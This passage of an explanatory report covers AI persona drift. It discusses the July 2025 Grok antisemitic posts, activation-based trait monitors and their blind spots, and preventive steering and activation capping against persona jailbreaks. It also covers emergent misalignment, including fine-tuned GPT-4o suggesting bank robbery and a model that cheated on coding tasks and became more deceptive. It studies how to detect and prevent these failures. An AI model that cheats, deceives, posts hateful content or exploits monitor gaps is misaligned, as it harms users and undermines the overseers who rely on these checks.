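Anyone who can type to a model can give it a persona prompt, but only its developer and people who run an open-weight model themselves can steer it by changing its activations. Developers do steer their own closed models. For example, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes how Anthropic made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up a feature for the bridge.

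Safeguards that work on activations have the same limit. A business that pays to use a closed model can't use them unless the developer builds them in. Someone who downloads a model can add such a safeguard, but can also remove it.

OpenAI lists six personalities that ChatGPT users can choose instead of the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The choice applies to every chat, including existing ones, though a saved memory or an instruction in the conversation can weaken its effect. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* describes further settings for increasing or reducing warmth, enthusiasm, lists and emojis.

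OpenAI says a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. Its help page supports this with sample answers instead of measurements, and some of the samples differ in more than tone. When a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that someone read an hour ago, the Professional answer is yes, while the Efficient answer is that the user can't conclude anything without more data.

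OpenAI also recommends the Friendly personality for decision support, where a model that agrees too readily could do serious harm. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompting models to be warm reduced accuracy less than training them to be warm, so the effect on ChatGPT's accuracy may be small. Accuracy scores for each personality would show how large it is.

### The July 2025 change to Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. Over the first weekend of July 2025, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt. One told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and another to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

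By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It posted antisemitic stereotypes about a surname and named Hitler as the right person to deal with Jewish people. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into posting worse. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, and Grok stopped posting text by the afternoon. Grok's official account said xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

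xAI later blamed different instructions. In its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally added some outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company said it had tested the instructions to find the ones responsible, and it named three lines, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of the post, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI said these lines made Grok go along with hateful threads when it should have refused. It removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

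The timing fits this account, since 3 p.m. on Tuesday is 16 hours after 11 p.m. on Monday. But the weekend's instructions were also in the prompt for much of that period, so the timing can't show which set of instructions mattered, or whether the effect required both.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper later tested Grok's past system prompts on 41 political questions. Grok avoided saying whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but said the left had been when given the July 6 prompt. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

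This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's stated politics. It is much weaker evidence that they caused the praise for Hitler, because answering a survey question is very different from replying in a thread full of neo-Nazis. On July 15, xAI restored the line permitting Grok to be politically incorrect, so the company evidently didn't regard it as the main problem. By then xAI had changed other instructions too, so we can't determine the line's effect from Grok's later behaviour either.

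Besides the instructions, Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). To separate these causes, a tester would have to replay the same threads many times on the same version of the model, adding or removing one line of the instructions at a time. xAI says it ran such experiments, but its statement doesn't give the results.

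If xAI's account is right, testing the published prompt would have missed the cause, because the outdated lines came in through code. Two of the three lines also look harmless, since they only ask for a matching tone and an engaging reply. Operators therefore need to record and test the complete text that reaches the model.

The posts also affected later answers. By July 15, the new Grok 4 was searching the web when users asked for its surname and finding the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison notes that xAI then told the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of past versions of Grok.

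### Projecting activations to watch for drift

Someone with access to a model's activations can look for a personality shift without waiting for a bad reply. They usually project the activations onto a personality vector, as in the two-number example earlier. Sun and Zhang averaged the activations over all the tokens of an answer and projected that average, which gives one score per answer. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), Chen and colleagues used projections to monitor traits during use, to predict how fine-tuning would shift them, and to flag training data likely to cause a shift.

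An operator also has to choose the score threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 answers a day and 1 in 1,000 normal answers scores above the threshold, producing about 100 false alarms a day. If 10 answers a day have drifted and the monitor catches 9 of them, about 92% of the alarms are false. These alarms can help choose conversations for a person to read, but they would be a poor reason to cut a user off automatically.

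A high projection onto a trait vector also doesn't always mean the model has taken on the trait. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues studied respond to the emotions of other characters in a text, so a monitor for malice might well flag a crime novel. An operator's persona can also alter the trait vectors, so a threshold set on the default assistant may be wrong for a customised one.

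The standard method produces no vector to project onto for some traits, such as "evil" in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues report that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can be used instead. They leave open whether their results for a model still hold after fine-tuning, which a developer would need to know before using old vectors to monitor a retrained model.

People without access to activations can monitor the text instead. *Nautilus Compass* proposes a detector that compares each prompt with reference statements written by users, such as a note about a mistake the assistant keeps repeating. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, uses one set of questions scored by a judge model and another that checks whether the model still follows a simple format rule. The format check needs no judge, so a judge's bias can't distort it, but a model could keep following the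 rule while its advice gets worse.

Reminding a model of its persona during a long conversation also helps somewhat. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), all five kinds of reminder slowed a simulated student's drift from its assigned persona, but none stopped it. Using a monitor only to decide when to repeat a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating it on a schedule. Reminders about the specific behaviour that had drifted helped most.

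### Screening data and steering during training

A personality shift that comes from training data is easier to prevent than to notice later. Before training, a developer can project both the answers in the training set and the model's own answers onto a trait vector, then compare the scores. If the training answers score much higher for flattery, training on them will probably make the model more flattering. This comparison can catch examples that look harmless individually, but only for traits the developer checks.

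When the developer can't remove the data, another option is preventive steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains. Training changes the weights to make the training answers more likely. If the vector already pushes the model towards flattery, for example, training doesn't need to change the weights as much in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training, and ideally the model has learned everything in the data except the flattery.

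Chen and Arditi recommended this method over steering the finished model because it preserved scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* by training three models on data that encourages hallucination or sycophancy, with steering coefficients from 0 to 3. Without steering, this training raised trait ratings to between 89% and 100%. The table shows, in percentages, how the strongest steering affected the trait and results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

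| Model and trait | Trait rating, strongest steering | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
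| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

Steering against hallucination restored many refusals, but most of the hallucination remained. Steering against sycophancy worked best on Llama, but it also made that model slightly less safe on HarmBench. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as the coefficient varied, so they did not reflect these effects.

The safety tests also gave conflicting results, so a developer who ran only one of the three could have reported that steering made the model safer, less safe or neither. On the larger Qwen model, steering against sycophancy left the HarmBench result unchanged and lowered the score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, where lower is safer. On XSTest, it raised compliance with unsafe prompts from 42% to 59%.

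We should be somewhat cautious about the large gains in the hallucination rows, because the hallucination data had weakened refusals and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted this. They didn't run the safety tests on the original models, so we can't tell whether 22% is better or worse than before any training. They also didn't steer with random vectors, which might protect refusals too if adding any large vector makes training less effective. Each result comes from a single training run. They steered at only one layer, which may be why so much of the trait remained.

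Side effects are common when people steer finished models too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects on two Gemma 2 models and found that no steering method clearly beat prompting when all eleven were considered. Developers may be able to predict some side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others. The size of the side effects depended mainly on which behaviour they steered, and the unsteered model's activations helped predict the direction.

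### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had moved from their usual character. An alternative, building a separate monitor for every bad trait, would be a lot of work and would miss the traits nobody listed.

The researchers first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and hive. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded answers in which the model didn't play the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get vectors for the roles. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors differ most.

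In all three models, the most important direction ran from fantastical or wandering characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to roles like reviewer and analyst. The default assistant was almost at the analyst end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. Steering a model away from the assistant end of this axis made it more likely to claim a human past or, at the extreme, to write mystical prose.

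They next simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and three other models playing the user. The tested models stayed near the assistant's end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, so the data only partly fit the gradual change that "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and complied with harmful requests. A series of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back to its usual range,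 and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

Distance from the assistant is also an imperfect predictor of harmful answers. When the researchers gave a model a role and then a harmful question, the correlation between its position and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Answers near the assistant's end were very rarely harmful.

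### Capping the activations

To keep a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall too far from the assistant's end:

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 7, min(7 − 5, 0) is 0, so the activation doesn't change. If the projection is 2, min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. Ordinary steering would shift both activations by the same amount.

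The researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the threshold τ at roughly the average projection of assistant answers. Many normal answers must fall below that average, so the cap probably adjusts ordinary conversations as well as those that have gone wrong.

With the best settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a persona designed to get it answered. Scores on four tests of ability (following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence) did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. This is a much better trade-off than in most of the steering results earlier in this report.

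Such prompts worked on the unmodified models 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% relative reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Without the persona, the same questions produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues also used these tests to choose the layers and the cap, so new attacks might succeed more often.

The 60% figure comes from deliberate attacks. There is much less evidence that capping helps when conversations drift without an attack, only a few replayed conversations. Without capping, Qwen called a user who believed they had awakened it "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" in one conversation, and Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind in another. With capping, the models were more cautious and suggested contact with other people. These are large improvements, but the replays reused the user's original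 messages word for word, so they don't show how a user would have reacted to the capped replies.

Real conversations can also last far longer than 15 turns. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025. ChatGPT soon called his doubts about modern science "incredibly insightful", and the conversation went on for weeks. Long coding sessions need testing too, because *ContextEcho* found drift in them, while Lu and colleagues found hardly any in short coding chats.

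Lu and colleagues didn't report capping results for Gemma, and none of their three models was a frontier model or used written reasoning. They also didn't measure how capping affects a persona that an operator wants. A capped model would still take on a role, but pulling it towards the default assistant could make a game character dull. None of the four ability tests would detect this dullness.

Steering a model towards a trait that seems typical of an assistant is not a safe substitute for capping. When the researchers repeated their analysis with 240 traits, conscientiousness lay at the assistant's end. Yet in *Persona Non Grata*, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards conscientiousness made it much less safe.

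### When narrow training changes the whole character

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its character far beyond that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

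The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside the model. Of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and steered the original model with each. Of the ten features that affected misalignment most, the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

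Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. In their view, fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a bad character because such a character is more likely to give that advice, and this makes its other habits more likely too. Some reasoning models trained to give bad advice mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

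Later studies support this explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. The bad training also weakened features linked to the assistant's identity, which fits the work on the Assistant Axis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any bad training, so they can't simply be a by-product of it, and compared them with random directions.

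The toxic persona feature might give developers an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activity rose at 5% bad data, when behavioural tests still detected no misalignment. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

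Another monitor gave less advance warning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nghiem and colleagues tracked models along trait directions during fine-tuning and distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly. But their monitor detected the drift at about the point in training when the responses became measurably misaligned. This doesn't quite conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, who varied the share of bad data instead of following the course of training. *A Calibrated Instrument* also points out that none of these monitoring studies reports a null test, which would show how often a monitor detects drift when there is none.

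Wang and colleagues could also repair the model trained on insecure code with little data. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Some kinds of misbehaviour still remained above their original level after further training, and the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A developer who repairs a model this way should therefore retest the narrow task as well as the general behaviour.

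This case was easy to investigate, as the researchers acknowledge, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was and had questions that reliably produced it. A developer looking for an unknown change would have to work out which of many altered features mattered.

### A checklist for use

The first three checks need no access to the model's internals. They don't include a questionnaire because the risk experiments showed that a model's answers can change while its choices stay the same.

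| Check | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Record all the text that reaches the model, and repeat the tests whenever it changes | Updates to the model itself, and drift within a conversation |
| Replay long conversations, including hostile threads and distressed users | Subjects outside the set, and how users would react to different replies |
| Check replies against fixed rules, and remind the model of whatever has slipped | Bad advice in the right style and format |
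| Project activations onto trait vectors | Traits without a vector, and shifts that a persona hides by altering the vector |
| Screen training data before fine-tuning | Harm along directions that nobody checked |
| Run several safety tests after preventive steering | Kinds of attack that none of the tests include |
| Cap activations along the Assistant Axis | Harmful answers in the assistant's normal character, and anyone who removes the cap from an open-weight model |
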